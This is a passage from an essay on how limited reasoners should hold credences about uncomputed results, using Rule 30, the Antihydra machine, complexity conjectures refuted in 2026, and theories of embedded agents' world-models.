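- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if its record, the total reward in these tests minus the total it promised, falls without limit.

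Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed sum and a bet on a binary digit of pi, which pays 1 or 0. The digit's position doubles each time. Oesterheld and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, it is an open question whether anyone can guess the nth digit better than chance in far fewer than n steps. The table shows the likely records of three hypotheses that always recommend the bet, after 100 tests in which half the digits are 1s.

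| Promise per bet | Total promised | Total received | Record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 50 | +10 |

The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis that promises 0.8, whose record keeps falling, but not the one that promises 0.4, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.4. The same applies to promises of 0.49 or 0.499, which push the estimates up towards 0.5. Another hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises that amount. Its record is always 0, so the agent's estimates must also eventually be at least the fixed sum.

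Because the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn these amounts on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by betting when the fixed sum is below 0.5 and taking the sum when it is above 0.5, with exceptions that become vanishingly rare. Under standard decision theory, as Savage had noticed, the agent should compute the digit first.

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory also covers a case in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. An agent can take a certain 0.5, or choose a second option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the 0.5 in this decision and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the agent knows everything its program will do and always picks the better option. If it is going to take the 0.5, the second option is worth 1, so it should choose that. If it is going to choose the second option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the 0.5.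 Either choice contradicts the assumption that the agent picks the better option. An agent that meets the theory's conditions learns to take the 0.5, because a hypothesis that recommends this and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always accurate.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can meet the conditions. If one option always guarantees a given reward, such an agent learns to earn at least that much, so in the long run it avoids Dutch books. It also learns to value a pseudorandom gamble at no less than its average payoff.

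Oesterheld and colleagues' theory is narrower than logical induction in one respect, because the agent learns to do well only in its current decision and ignores the effect on later ones. It also shares the main weakness of logical induction, which is that an agent that meets the conditions will eventually treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets but need not do so at the start. They say they do not provide a theory of how best to spend ten hours of computing time, or of what odds to accept from a colleague on an unproved conjecture, and that no such theory can exist.

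## Beliefs about outputs nobody has computed, since 2018

Mathematicians and computer scientists have long held opinions about unfinished calculations without relying on a theory of how to form them. They trust unproved formulas, feel sure that certain programs never stop, and occasionally publish odds on conjectures. Results announced in autumn 2026 settled several of those conjectures, so we can now check some of these opinions.

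### Shortcuts and their limits

The safest way to learn a distant output without running the program is to use a shortcut that someone has proved correct. Rule 90 has an excellent one. Each new cell depends only on the neighbours of the cell above it:

new cell = left XOR right

XOR is addition that tracks only whether the result is odd or even. A pattern that starts from a single black cell therefore grows like Pascal's triangle, in which each number is the sum of the two above it, with black cells where the numbers are odd and white cells where they are even. Number k in row t of the triangle, counting both from 0, is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things from t. It is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same position in the binary form of t.

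In binary, 2²⁰ is a 1 followed by twenty zeros, so C(2²⁰, k) is odd only when k is 0 or 2²⁰. Row 2²⁰ of Rule 90 therefore has exactly two black cells, one at each end. Finding this by simulation would take about 10¹² updates. Row 10⁹ is hardly more difficult to work out by this method. The number 10⁹ has thirteen 1s in binary, and k can include or leave out each of them, so the row has 2¹³ = 8,192 black cells.

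The centre column is easier still because the pattern is symmetrical. The left and right neighbours of a centre cell always match, and the XOR of two matching cells is white, so every centre cell after row 0 is white.

Nobody has found anything comparable for the centre column of Rule 30. Wolfram has offered three prizes, for determining whether the column ever starts repeating, whether black and white cells are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the cell in row t always takes at least about t steps. All three appear to be unclaimed. Direct simulation takes about t² steps, so a method that took t^1.5 steps would be faster and still consistent with a yes to the last question.

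The claim that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, but it only concerns how long it takes to be certain of an output. An output that is slow to compute can still be easy to guess. For example, a program could take a row number and output 1 if the next hundred centre cells of Rule 30 are all black, and 0 otherwise. Computing its output is probably about as slow as running Rule 30, but 0 is an excellent guess, because in a random column the next hundred cells would all be black only about once in 10³⁰ times.

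For some programs, we can prove that no great speed-up exists. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns did this in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem. One version of the argument uses a program D, which works as follows:

1. D receives the text of a program M followed by any amount of padding, n characters in all.
2. D runs M on this same input for n³ steps.
3. If M finishes and outputs 1, D outputs 0. Otherwise D outputs 1.

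D takes somewhat more than n³ steps, because imitating another program takes extra steps. Suppose some program M gave the same answers as D in about n² steps. If we gave D the text of M with enough padding, D would run M to the end and then output something different, which contradicts the assumption. So no program can reproduce D's answers in about n² steps. If we replace n³ with 2ⁿ, the same argument gives a program whose answers take exponential time to find.

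The earlier argument against a universal shortcut required a new program to defeat each proposed method. D alone defeats them all, and the proof doesn't assume that P and NP are different. But D was designed for the purpose, and the theorem doesn't identify which naturally occurring programs are like it. Rule 110, a relative of Rule 30, can imitate any program without slowing it down too much, so no fast method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row that we could describe. Nobody knows whether Rule 30 can also imitate programs this efficiently. Even for Rule 110, the theorem doesn't settle whether a particular starting row has a shortcut.

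### When one half is the right credence

Someone who knows Rule 30 but has no shortcut to its outputs might rely on statistics. Of the first billion centre cells, only 25,038 more than half are black. A billion tosses of a fair coin would miss an even split by at least that much about one time in nine, so the count is consistent with a fair coin.

To justify a credence of one half, the holder needs not only the count but also some reason to think that there is no pattern they could use. A column that alternated between black and white would split evenly, but anyone who noticed the pattern should be certain of every cell.

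A pseudorandom column meets this condition, and one half is then the best credence as measured by squared error. Someone who gives every cell a credence of 0.5 that it is black has an average squared error of 0.25. A constant credence of 0.6 raises the average to 0.26, and 0.99 raises it to 0.49. To get below 0.25, the person would have to give black cells higher credences than white ones. That would require a feasible rule for telling them apart, which a pseudorandom column doesn't allow.

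Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, build a general theory on this idea. They argue that when a problem is too hard to solve exactly, a reasoner with limited resources should treat its answer as a random variable. Their estimators are polynomial-time algorithms, and no other polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a noticeably lower average squared error. The average is over a random choice of question, so the theory gives a policy for many questions. It applies to the cell in row 10⁹ only to the extent that the person knows nothing that distinguishes this cell from the others.

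Doing most of a computation may not improve your guess about its output. Someone who has run Rule 30 as far as row 999,999,000 has done 99.9998 per cent of the updates and may still have no better guess than one half. The computer scientist Barak observes in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* that stopping an arbitrary program early generally gives you nothing. He contrasts this with methods such as gradient descent, which improve an answer gradually, as Good's chess player did by looking further ahead.

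Whether a sequence counts as pseudorandom depends on how much time the tests have. A test with enough time can run Rule 30 and compare its output with the sequence. For the cell in row t, the relevant tests run in time polynomial in the number of digits in t.

We can construct some pseudorandom sequences without any unproved assumption if the program that generates them is allowed to take longer than the tests. Suppose all the betting strategies that run within some time limit pool their money, each with a fixed share. To choose the next bit, the program calculates the pool's bet and outputs whichever bit brings the pool no gain. The pool never grows, so no strategy in it can become rich. If 1s kept turning up more than half the time, a strategy that bet a small part of its money on 1 every time would become rich, so the bits must split evenly in the long run. The program is slower than the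 strategies because it has to calculate all their bets.

Rule 30 was not constructed this way, so anyone who relies on pseudorandomness has to assume that no fast method can predict its centre column. Nobody has proved this assumption, which is stronger than irreducibility, as the program that looks for a hundred black cells shows.

Cryptographers need a different assumption, because their generators must be fast even though an attacker may have much more time. Suppose a program stretches a secret 100-bit seed into 200 bits. If P = NP, an attacker could quickly check whether any seed produces a given 200-bit string, and could do the same for much larger generators. The results of 200 coin tosses would match some seed's output with a probability of at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the check would almost always distinguish them from the program's output. Fast generators that resist every polynomial-time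 attack can therefore exist only if P ≠ NP, and nobody has shown that P ≠ NP is enough to guarantee that they exist.

### Treating unknowns as independent

Mathematicians can sometimes estimate an output from the way the program works, instead of counting earlier outputs. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu studied a principle they called the presumption of independence. If we know the average values of X and Y but nothing about how they are connected, we estimate the average of X times Y by multiplying the averages, and we keep that estimate until somebody finds a connection.

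Their examples include twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number n, roughly one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summing this probability over all n up to a billion gives about 2.6 million pairs.

However, the two numbers are not independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which makes a pair of primes more likely. We can correct the estimate for each prime p by comparing the chance that p divides neither number with what that chance would be if the numbers were independent.

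| Prime | Chance if independent | Actual chance | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 |

Multiplying the corrections for all primes gives about 1.32, which raises the estimate to 3,425,308 pairs. The true number is 3,424,506, so the error is about 0.02 per cent. The estimate grows without limit as we go past a billion, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes but doesn't prove it.

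The same method applies to Rule 30. Suppose each cell in a row is black with probability 0.2, independently of the others. At least one of the centre and right cells is black with probability 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the new cell is black with probability 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.36 = 0.416. Repeating the calculation gives 0.53, 0.49 and 0.51 for the next rows, then settles at 0.5. This supports a credence of one half that a distant cell is black, without anyone computing that cell.

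The calculation also gives 0.5 for Rule 90, where it is badly wrong. Row 2²⁰ has two black cells in more than two million, and the centre cell is never black after row 0. The presumption fails at the centre because the cells on either side are mirror images. Someone who had not noticed this symmetry could reasonably hold a credence of one half, but would have to give it up on noticing. Someone who holds Rule 30 has the same kind of support for one half, plus the evidence of a billion cells and the fact that nobody has yet found a relevant connection.

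Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an algorithm that would take a quantity and a list of arguments about it and return the best estimate based on those arguments. It should accept the corrections for twin primes, but nobody should be able to push it towards a false answer by choosing which connections to mention. They listed properties the algorithm should have, found that no existing proposal had them all, and left open whether any algorithm could.

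Heuristics of this kind can support much greater confidence about claims that cover infinitely many cases. Gödel suggested, for example, that for every n above 1, pi has at least one nonzero digit between its nth and n²th digits. Suppose we have checked this up to n = 10. For n = 11 to be an exception, all 109 digits between the 11th and the 121st would have to be 0, which has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁹ if the digits behave like random ones. Later cases add almost nothing to the chance of an exception, because the required run of zeros gets longer so quickly.

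### The Antihydra

The busy beaver problem gives a stronger example. Brubaker's *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra* explains that each busy beaver number measures the most complex computation that a Turing machine with a given number of rules can complete. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To find the sixth number, BB(6), researchers must determine which six-rule machines eventually halt. In June 2024 they discovered the Antihydra, a six-rule machine whose behaviour can be described with arithmetic.

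The machine in effect starts with the number 8 and a score of 0. If the number is even, it adds 2 to the score, and if the number is odd, it subtracts 1. It then multiplies the number by 3/2, rounding down, and repeats. The machine halts if the score ever drops below 0.

| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score afterwards | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

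If odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the score would rise by half a point per step on average. We can also work out the chance r that it ever drops one point below where it is now. The next step takes it down a point with probability 1/2. Otherwise the score goes up two points and must then drop three, which has probability r³. So

r = 1/2 + r³/2

The solution between 0 and 1 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618, and the chance of ever dropping n points is this number to the power n. According to bbchallenge, an online collaboration on busy beavers, the machine's chance of halting from the score it has reached is less than this number to the power 2³⁷, or about 2.9 × 10^−28,723,042,565. The collaboration concludes that the Antihydra "probviously" runs for ever, meaning probably and obviously, though nobody has proved it. bbchallenge's *BB(6)* still listed the sixth busy beaver number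 as unsolved in July 2026.

A reasonable credence that the machine halts is probably much higher than that figure. The calculation treats odd and even numbers like coin tosses, but the first number determines all the others. If there is even one chance in a trillion that an undiscovered pattern makes odd numbers dominate later on, that adds far more to the probability of halting than the chance of odd numbers dominating by luck. Someone who holds a program can be very confident of an output on heuristic grounds, but they should not be more confident of the output than of the heuristic.

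### What mathematicians expected of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had heuristic support of the same sort long before its proof in November 2026. Give each whole number a score of 0 if some prime divides it more than once, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors or −1 if it has an odd number. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the running total of these scores, up to N, grows more slowly than N raised to any power greater than 1/2. Totals of coin tosses behave the same way. In 1931 the French mathematician Arnaud Denjoy pointed out that if the scores were like coin tosses, the hypothesis would be true with probability 1.

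A related conjecture shows that this argument could be a better guide than checking cases. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that for every N above 1, the total never gets further from 0 than the square root of N. This held in every case anyone checked. But a long enough series of coin tosses would break this limit, so the argument counted against the conjecture. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture was false, without finding a specific N for which it fails.

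Some leading mathematicians were not convinced that the Riemann hypothesis was true. In 1962 J. E. Littlewood wrote that he believed it to be false and knew of no real evidence for it. He gave no probability, and few others did. *predicting when pnp is resolved*, a 2019 post on Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan's complexity blog, remarks that people talk a lot about betting on P versus NP, but that data for other problems is scant. The proof confirms what many expected, but there are few recorded probabilities to score against it.

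### Williams's odds

In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a table of estimated likelihoods for the main open problems in his field. He warned that the exact numbers were not rigorous and that the comparisons between problems mattered more. He discussed three of the estimates with Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist*, and these three make a useful test of coherence. NEXP is the class of problems for which a correct "yes" can be checked in exponential time given the right evidence, and coNEXP is the same for a correct "no". EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

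| Claim | Williams's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| P = NP | 20% |
| EXP = NEXP | 55% |
| NEXP = coNEXP | 80% |

Each claim implies the next. If P = NP, a fast method for NP problems also works on NEXP problems once we write them out at exponential length. If EXP = NEXP, a computer can solve any NEXP problem outright, so it can also answer the opposite question. Coherent probabilities must therefore rise or stay level down the table, as Williams's do. Coherence still allows a wide range of probabilities. Williams first put P = NP at about 25 per cent and lowered it after his college classmate Scott Aaronson protested.

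Williams explained that researchers keep discovering surprisingly fast algorithms, while proofs that a problem is hard usually confirm what everyone expected. His intuition about what algorithms cannot do has often been wrong, so he trusts it less. Lance Fortnow replied in *NP is Hard* (2018), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that a 20 per cent probability for P = NP was "nearly 20% too high". He thought people who argued from past surprises were ignoring the great majority of theorems that turned out as expected, and that there had been no surprises on that scale since the early 1990s.

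### The Exponential Time Hypothesis falls

The problem 3-SAT asks whether n variables can be made true or false so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that there is some number c above 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, holds that the smallest achievable exponent approaches n as the conditions get longer.

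Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes the OpenAI algorithm that refuted both hypotheses. Its running time is roughly 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n / √(log n). The factor multiplying n in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c above 0. Anthropic's AI found a different refutation, using an algorithm that also counts the solutions, as Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) notes. Both companies had their proofs checked by computer. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

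With a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still 0.75n with 2⁶⁴ variables, and it falls to 0.5n only at 2²⁵⁶. Szeider worked out from the algorithm's own settings, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Aaronson had relied on the standard view that enormous constants rarely matter in practice, but here they matter for every input that a computer could store. The refutation should therefore change our beliefs about growth in the limit, but it tells us very little about how long any actual 3-SAT problem will take.

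Williams had long doubted the stronger hypothesis. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a set of slides for a talk, he said that he believed it was false and that this was a minority opinion. The table also implies a minimum probability that ETH is false. P = NP would make ETH false, so anyone who gives P = NP a probability of 20 per cent must give at least 20 per cent to ETH being false.

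Gasarch, by contrast, had believed ETH. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a document that he wrote about two years before the refutation but never posted. In it he also endorsed two other conjectures. One was that no algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to 0, is faster than n² by any fixed power of n. The other was that n³ is a similar limit for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network. Anthropic has since found algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. On a list of a billion numbers, the first would save less than 2 per cent of the work, even if each step took no longer than before.

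Gasarch scored himself one out of four; his one success was the Unique Games Conjecture, which AI had proved. The conjecture is that finding even approximate solutions to a certain type of puzzle is as hard as solving the hardest problems in NP.

### What a few results can show

A single result is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose one expert had given ETH a probability of 95 per cent, another had given it 70 per cent, and it turned out to be false. The first expert allowed a 5 per cent chance of that result and the second 30 per cent, so it favours the second by six to one. But well-calibrated people who say 95 per cent are still wrong one time in twenty, and it takes many forecasts to tell whether someone is well calibrated. If the Riemann hypothesis were proved, the result would favour a person who had been 99 per cent sure of it over one who had been 60 per cent sure by only 1.65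 to one.

Related results don't count as separate tests. SETH implies ETH, so anyone who believed both was bound to be wrong twice once ETH failed.

The order in which conjectures are settled also makes experts look worse than they are. Fortnow pointed out in 2018 that a single algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, while a proof of hardness has to rule out infinitely many algorithms. Suppose an expert gives 95 per cent to each of a hundred hardness conjectures, and five are false. The expert is perfectly calibrated, but if researchers find algorithms that refute those five before they prove any of the others, the expert will be wrong about the first five conjectures settled. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the OpenAI release that proved the Unique Games Conjecture contained solutions to under 10 per cent of the problems the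 company had given its AI. The solved problems are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

So the conjectures' failures in 2026 are some evidence for Williams's view that algorithms surprise us more often than proofs of hardness do, but they don't show how far we should lower our credence that P and NP are different. Gasarch's old document gives a reason not to lower it as much as for ETH. Much of the evidence for any hardness conjecture is that many people have looked for an algorithm and not found one. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP, so unsuccessful searches on any of those problems count as evidence that P and NP are different. Gasarch regretted that he had no such theorem for the three conjectures that have now failed. For example, only 15 to 20 problems were known to have fast algorithms if and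 only if 3SUM has one.

In *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, Barak (2012) defends drawing conclusions from this sort of evidence. He accepts that P versus NP may take decades to settle, but thinks that there can be "too much skepticism in science" and that ignoring all evidence short of proof would slow the search for truth.

The table shows where the main assumptions stood at the end of 2026.

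| Assumption | Status |
| --- | --- |
| P and NP are different | Open |
| 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some c above 0 (ETH) | False |
| 3-SAT needs about 2 to the power nᶜ steps for some c between 0 and 1 | Open; suggested by Gasarch as a replacement for ETH |
| 3SUM needs about n² steps | False |
| 3SUM needs about n^1.5 steps | Open; suggested by Gasarch |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Proved |
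| Fast pseudorandom generators exist | Open; would imply that P and NP are different |

Many results about other problems assumed ETH or SETH and are now unsupported, but Fortnow notes that they may still be true. The new algorithm doesn't improve on known algorithms for some famous problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of n cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. He says in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next, though he still expects P versus NP to need techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

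### Whether rationality requires the right answer

An expert who had a credence of 0.7 in the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 2018 was closer to the wrong answer than to the right one. Philosophers disagree about whether such an expert was also less than ideally rational.

Declan Smithies argued in 2015 that rationality requires logical omniscience. In his view, the logical fact itself justifies a belief about logic, and experience and reasoning only put people in a position to use that justification. Everyone therefore has justification to be certain of every logical truth, including those nobody will ever work out. The colour of the centre cell in row 10⁹ of Rule 30 follows by logic alone from the rule and the starting row, so by this standard a credence of one half in either colour is less than ideally rational.

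Smithies doesn't think we should blame people for this. He holds that our ordinary judgments of rationality, which make allowances for human limits, are compatible with a stricter ideal and even support it. An ideal can be worth having even if nobody can reach it. If we judge that a student who missed a two-step consequence reasoned less than perfectly, it is hard to say why the same should not apply to missing a consequence 10¹⁸ steps away, since any cut-off would reflect our abilities rather than the logic.

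Hacking and Pettigrew reject this ideal for limited agents. They can agree that the student fell short, because checking two steps takes almost no effort, but the person holding Rule 30 has made no mistake unless the answer is worth 10¹⁸ updates to them. Weighing effort against benefit gives a cut-off that differs from person to person but is not arbitrary.

Suppose that a normally reliable list misprints a black cell as white, and that a reader has no time to check. Most people would say that the reader ought to believe the list. Smithies holds that the reader still has justification to be certain that the cell is black, and that the list only prevents them from using it. If the reader simply guessed "black", their belief would match his ideal but wouldn't be based on that justification. Smithies can explain what is wrong with the guess, but his ideal doesn't specify which credence the reader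 should hold instead.

One suggestion is to get as close to the ideal as possible. Julia Staffel argued in 2019 that people whose credences are less incoherent can get more of the benefits of coherence, such as avoiding guaranteed losses. This works when someone can tell how to adjust their credences. A person who notices that their credences in a statement and its negation add up to 0.8 can raise them until they add up to 1. But for the cell in row 10⁹, the ideal credence is either 0 or 1, and a person who can't tell which doesn't know whether 0.6 is closer to the ideal than 0.5.

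Even if Smithies is right about the ideal, a limited agent therefore needs another standard for its credences. Squared error and the presumption of independence each provide part of that standard, but both depend on assumptions about the program that the agent usually can't prove. Defenders of the resource-based view also have to specify whose resources count. The refutations of ETH could in principle have been found in 2018, but the AI systems that found them did not yet exist. A credence of 0.7 in ETH may have been reasonable for an expert in 2018 but a serious mistake for a reasoner that could have found a refutation in an afternoon.

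## Whether an agent that holds its world's program has a model of that world, since 2018

People can agree that an agent holding Rule 30 has a complete and correct description of a world, even if they disagree about what credence it should have in a distant cell. Whether this description is also a model of the world depends on what a model has to do. It is a perfect model if a model only has to contain the information, but it may be useless for most rows if a model has to provide answers.

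### A short description of a distant state

The best argument that the holder has a model comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity, written K. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, discuss a basic fact about it. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

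K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a fixed constant. Running a program on some data therefore adds no more than about the length of the program to the information in the data, however long the run takes.

Suppose a generating program is 1,000 bits long, including its starting state, and we want the state at step 10⁶⁰. Writing 10⁶⁰ in binary takes 200 bits, so the state's complexity is at most 1,200 bits plus a constant. The state itself can be far larger. In Rule 30, for example, the pattern is about 2 × 10⁶⁰ cells wide at that step.

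Someone who holds the program needs only the 200-bit step number to specify the whole state. By this measure, a printout of the state would give them no further information. Claude Shannon's theory of communication leads to the same conclusion, because in that theory a message carries information only if the receiver's existing information does not already determine its content.

Both theories ignore running time. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x, however long that program takes to run. Computing Rule 30 cell by cell up to row 10⁶⁰ takes about 10¹²⁰ updates.

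Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who stress the limits of real agents, still see some merit in the argument. In *Embedded World-Models* (2018), they allow that on some definitions an agent can be "smaller than the world and yet contain the right world-model". Such an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. Demski and Garrabrant add that this is not what people usually mean when they say that a Bayesian knows something.

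### Testing a program and acting on it

Demski and Garrabrant call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the world it reasons about. An agent larger than its environment could hold an exact model of the environment and think through the results of every possible action. An embedded agent has no room to do this. It could easily store a 1,000-bit program that generates the world it is part of, so the difficulty is in running the program.

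A Bayesian test of a hypothesis requires the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Suppose an agent gives credence one half to each of two programs, A and B, and then sees that the centre cell of row 10⁹ is black. If the agent knew that A makes this cell black and B makes it white, it could conclude that A is the right program. If it has run neither program that far, it may give black a probability of one half under both, and the observation would then leave its credences unchanged. Like Garber's agent before the run, it has the right hypothesis on its list and has seen the decisive evidence, but has not yet learned that the hypothesis entails the evidence.

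The agent could instead divide its credence among the possible outputs of each program and rule out outputs as it finds proofs. Demski and Garrabrant report that beliefs revised this way keep swinging back and forth and never settle on reasonable estimates.

Choosing an action raises the same problem. Suppose the agent can change one cell of the starting row and wants the centre cell of row 10⁹ to be black. The program determines whether the change would help, but an agent that cannot run it that far might as well choose at random.

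Someone who thinks such an agent does have a model can reply that a rule is useful even if it isn't run from the beginning. Anyone who sees 2,001 consecutive cells in a row of Rule 30 can work out the cell 1,000 rows below the middle one. Each new row of known cells is two cells shorter than the last, so this takes 1,999 + 1,997 + ... + 1 = 1,000,000 updates. The method works as well at row 10⁶⁰ as at row 0. An agent that arrives late in its world's history can therefore test the rule and predict the near future, even though it has no hope of checking the starting row.

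This is a good reply if the agent can see individual cells. Most agents see only large-scale features of their world, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that they therefore need high-level models of things like tables and chairs in addition to the exact rules. An agent with limited computing power has to use its rougher models most of the time, decide when to switch to a more accurate one, and translate between them. The models may also contradict each other, either because a high-level model is only an approximation, which can be harmless, or because one of the models is wrong. Demski and Garrabrant argue that standard probability theory doesn't explain well how an agent should handle these problems.

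They also suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models. An agent that knew the exact laws of physics and wanted to protect a table would still have to work out which arrangements of particles are tables.

### Knowledge held inside the world

Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) defines knowledge for agents inside the universe they know about. He first objects to Hintikka's definition. Suppose someone multiplies two huge primes and honestly tells an agent the product. The product implies its prime factors, so by Hintikka's definition the agent knows them too, even without a computer. Wolpert calls this absurd. He adds that if we choose a moon rock's open worlds according to its temperature, the rock "knows" whether it is in sunlight. He thinks the definition fails because it does not require a knower to be able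 to answer questions.

Wolpert's own theory begins with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An agent in it is a device with a setup and a conclusion. The setup includes the question the agent considers and any apparatus it prepares, and the conclusion is yes or no. Both are facts about the history, because the agent is part of it. In a given set of histories, the agent knows that the sky is blue if it meets three conditions:

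1. For every colour, there is a setup that makes the agent answer correctly whether the sky is that colour, in every possible history with that setup.
2. In the given histories, the agent answers yes when it considers blue.
3. In the given histories, it answers no when it considers any other colour.

To apply this to Rule 30, suppose the possible histories have many different starting rows, and an agent can always tell which row is the actual one. That row determines the colour of the centre cell in row 10⁹. But to know the colour, the agent needs a setup that gives the right answer for every possible starting row, and it has none if it cannot do the computation. It then knows the starting row without knowing the colour that follows from it. Wolpert concludes that his theory avoids logical omniscience, because someone can know one fact, and know that it implies a second, without knowing the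 second, even though the second must be true.

Wolpert's theory does not cover someone who is already certain of both the rule and the starting row, because the cell then has the same colour in every history, and he requires the subject of a question to vary between histories. He notes that his definition would have to be weaker to include statements that are always true. If we dropped the requirement, an agent that always answered "black" would count as knowing the colour whenever the cell was black, just as a lucky guess passes the soundness test for algorithmic knowledge. The theory also doesn't count steps of computation, so it can't be used to find the row at which Ada's knowledge stops.

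Wolpert also proves limits that hold however much computing power an agent has. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature, and so knew the whole future as well as the past. Such an intellect could not correctly answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?", because both yes and no would be wrong. So no device inside a universe can answer every question about that universe correctly, even if the universe is finite and deterministic.

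A second theorem shows that two devices, Bob and Alice, cannot both predict each other without error if each can be set up in any way regardless of how the other is set up. If Bob predicts whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice predicts whether Bob will answer no, one of them must be wrong.

These theorems rule out perfect prediction, but an agent might still have a good model of a world that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. To make this consistent, the paper uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random wherever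 a definite answer would cause one. The true universe is then among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

This result suggests that an agent's position inside its world is not the main obstacle. But *Embedded World-Models* points out that agents that rely on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, so they know every consequence of their beliefs. The result does not help an agent that holds the right program but has no time to run it.

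### Separate beliefs about physics and computations

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose a theory in which an agent can be certain about physics and uncertain about computations. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of a list of programs. They call an assignment of an output to every program on the list a "computational universe". An agent that holds Rule 30 could be certain of the rule and the starting row but leave open two computational universes, one in which the program that computes the centre cell of row 10⁹ outputs "black" and one in which it outputs "white". One of these is impossible, like some of Hacking's personally possible worlds.

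The theory also deals with a gap in the argument from short descriptions. A program for a whole world does not specify where in that world the agent is. To predict what its camera will show next, the agent must know which part of the world's state is the camera. In Rule 30, a row number and a position in the row would be enough to locate it. Kosoy and Appel think that for a realistic physics, a description of how the physical state produces the agent's observations would probably be longer than the laws of physics.

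They avoid needing such a description by using a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which takes a joint belief and computes which programs the physical universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program to the extent that its physical state depends on the program's output. The agent can then locate itself by finding the inputs on which the universe runs the agent's code.

For example, suppose a lamp is always either green or red. It is green with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1, and with probability 0.3 if the program outputs 0.

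| | Program outputs 1 | Program outputs 0 | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp is green | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lamp is red | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The overlap in each row is the smaller of the two probabilities, and the overlaps add up to 0.4, so the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most 0.4. If the lamp were always green when the output was 1 and always red when it was 0, there would be no overlap, and the universe would certainly be running the program. If the output made no difference to the lamp, the total overlap would be 1, and the universe might not be running the program.

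The theory represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions because it must allow the agent to be completely uncertain about a program's output. With a single distribution, the bridge transform would count more or less every program as running.

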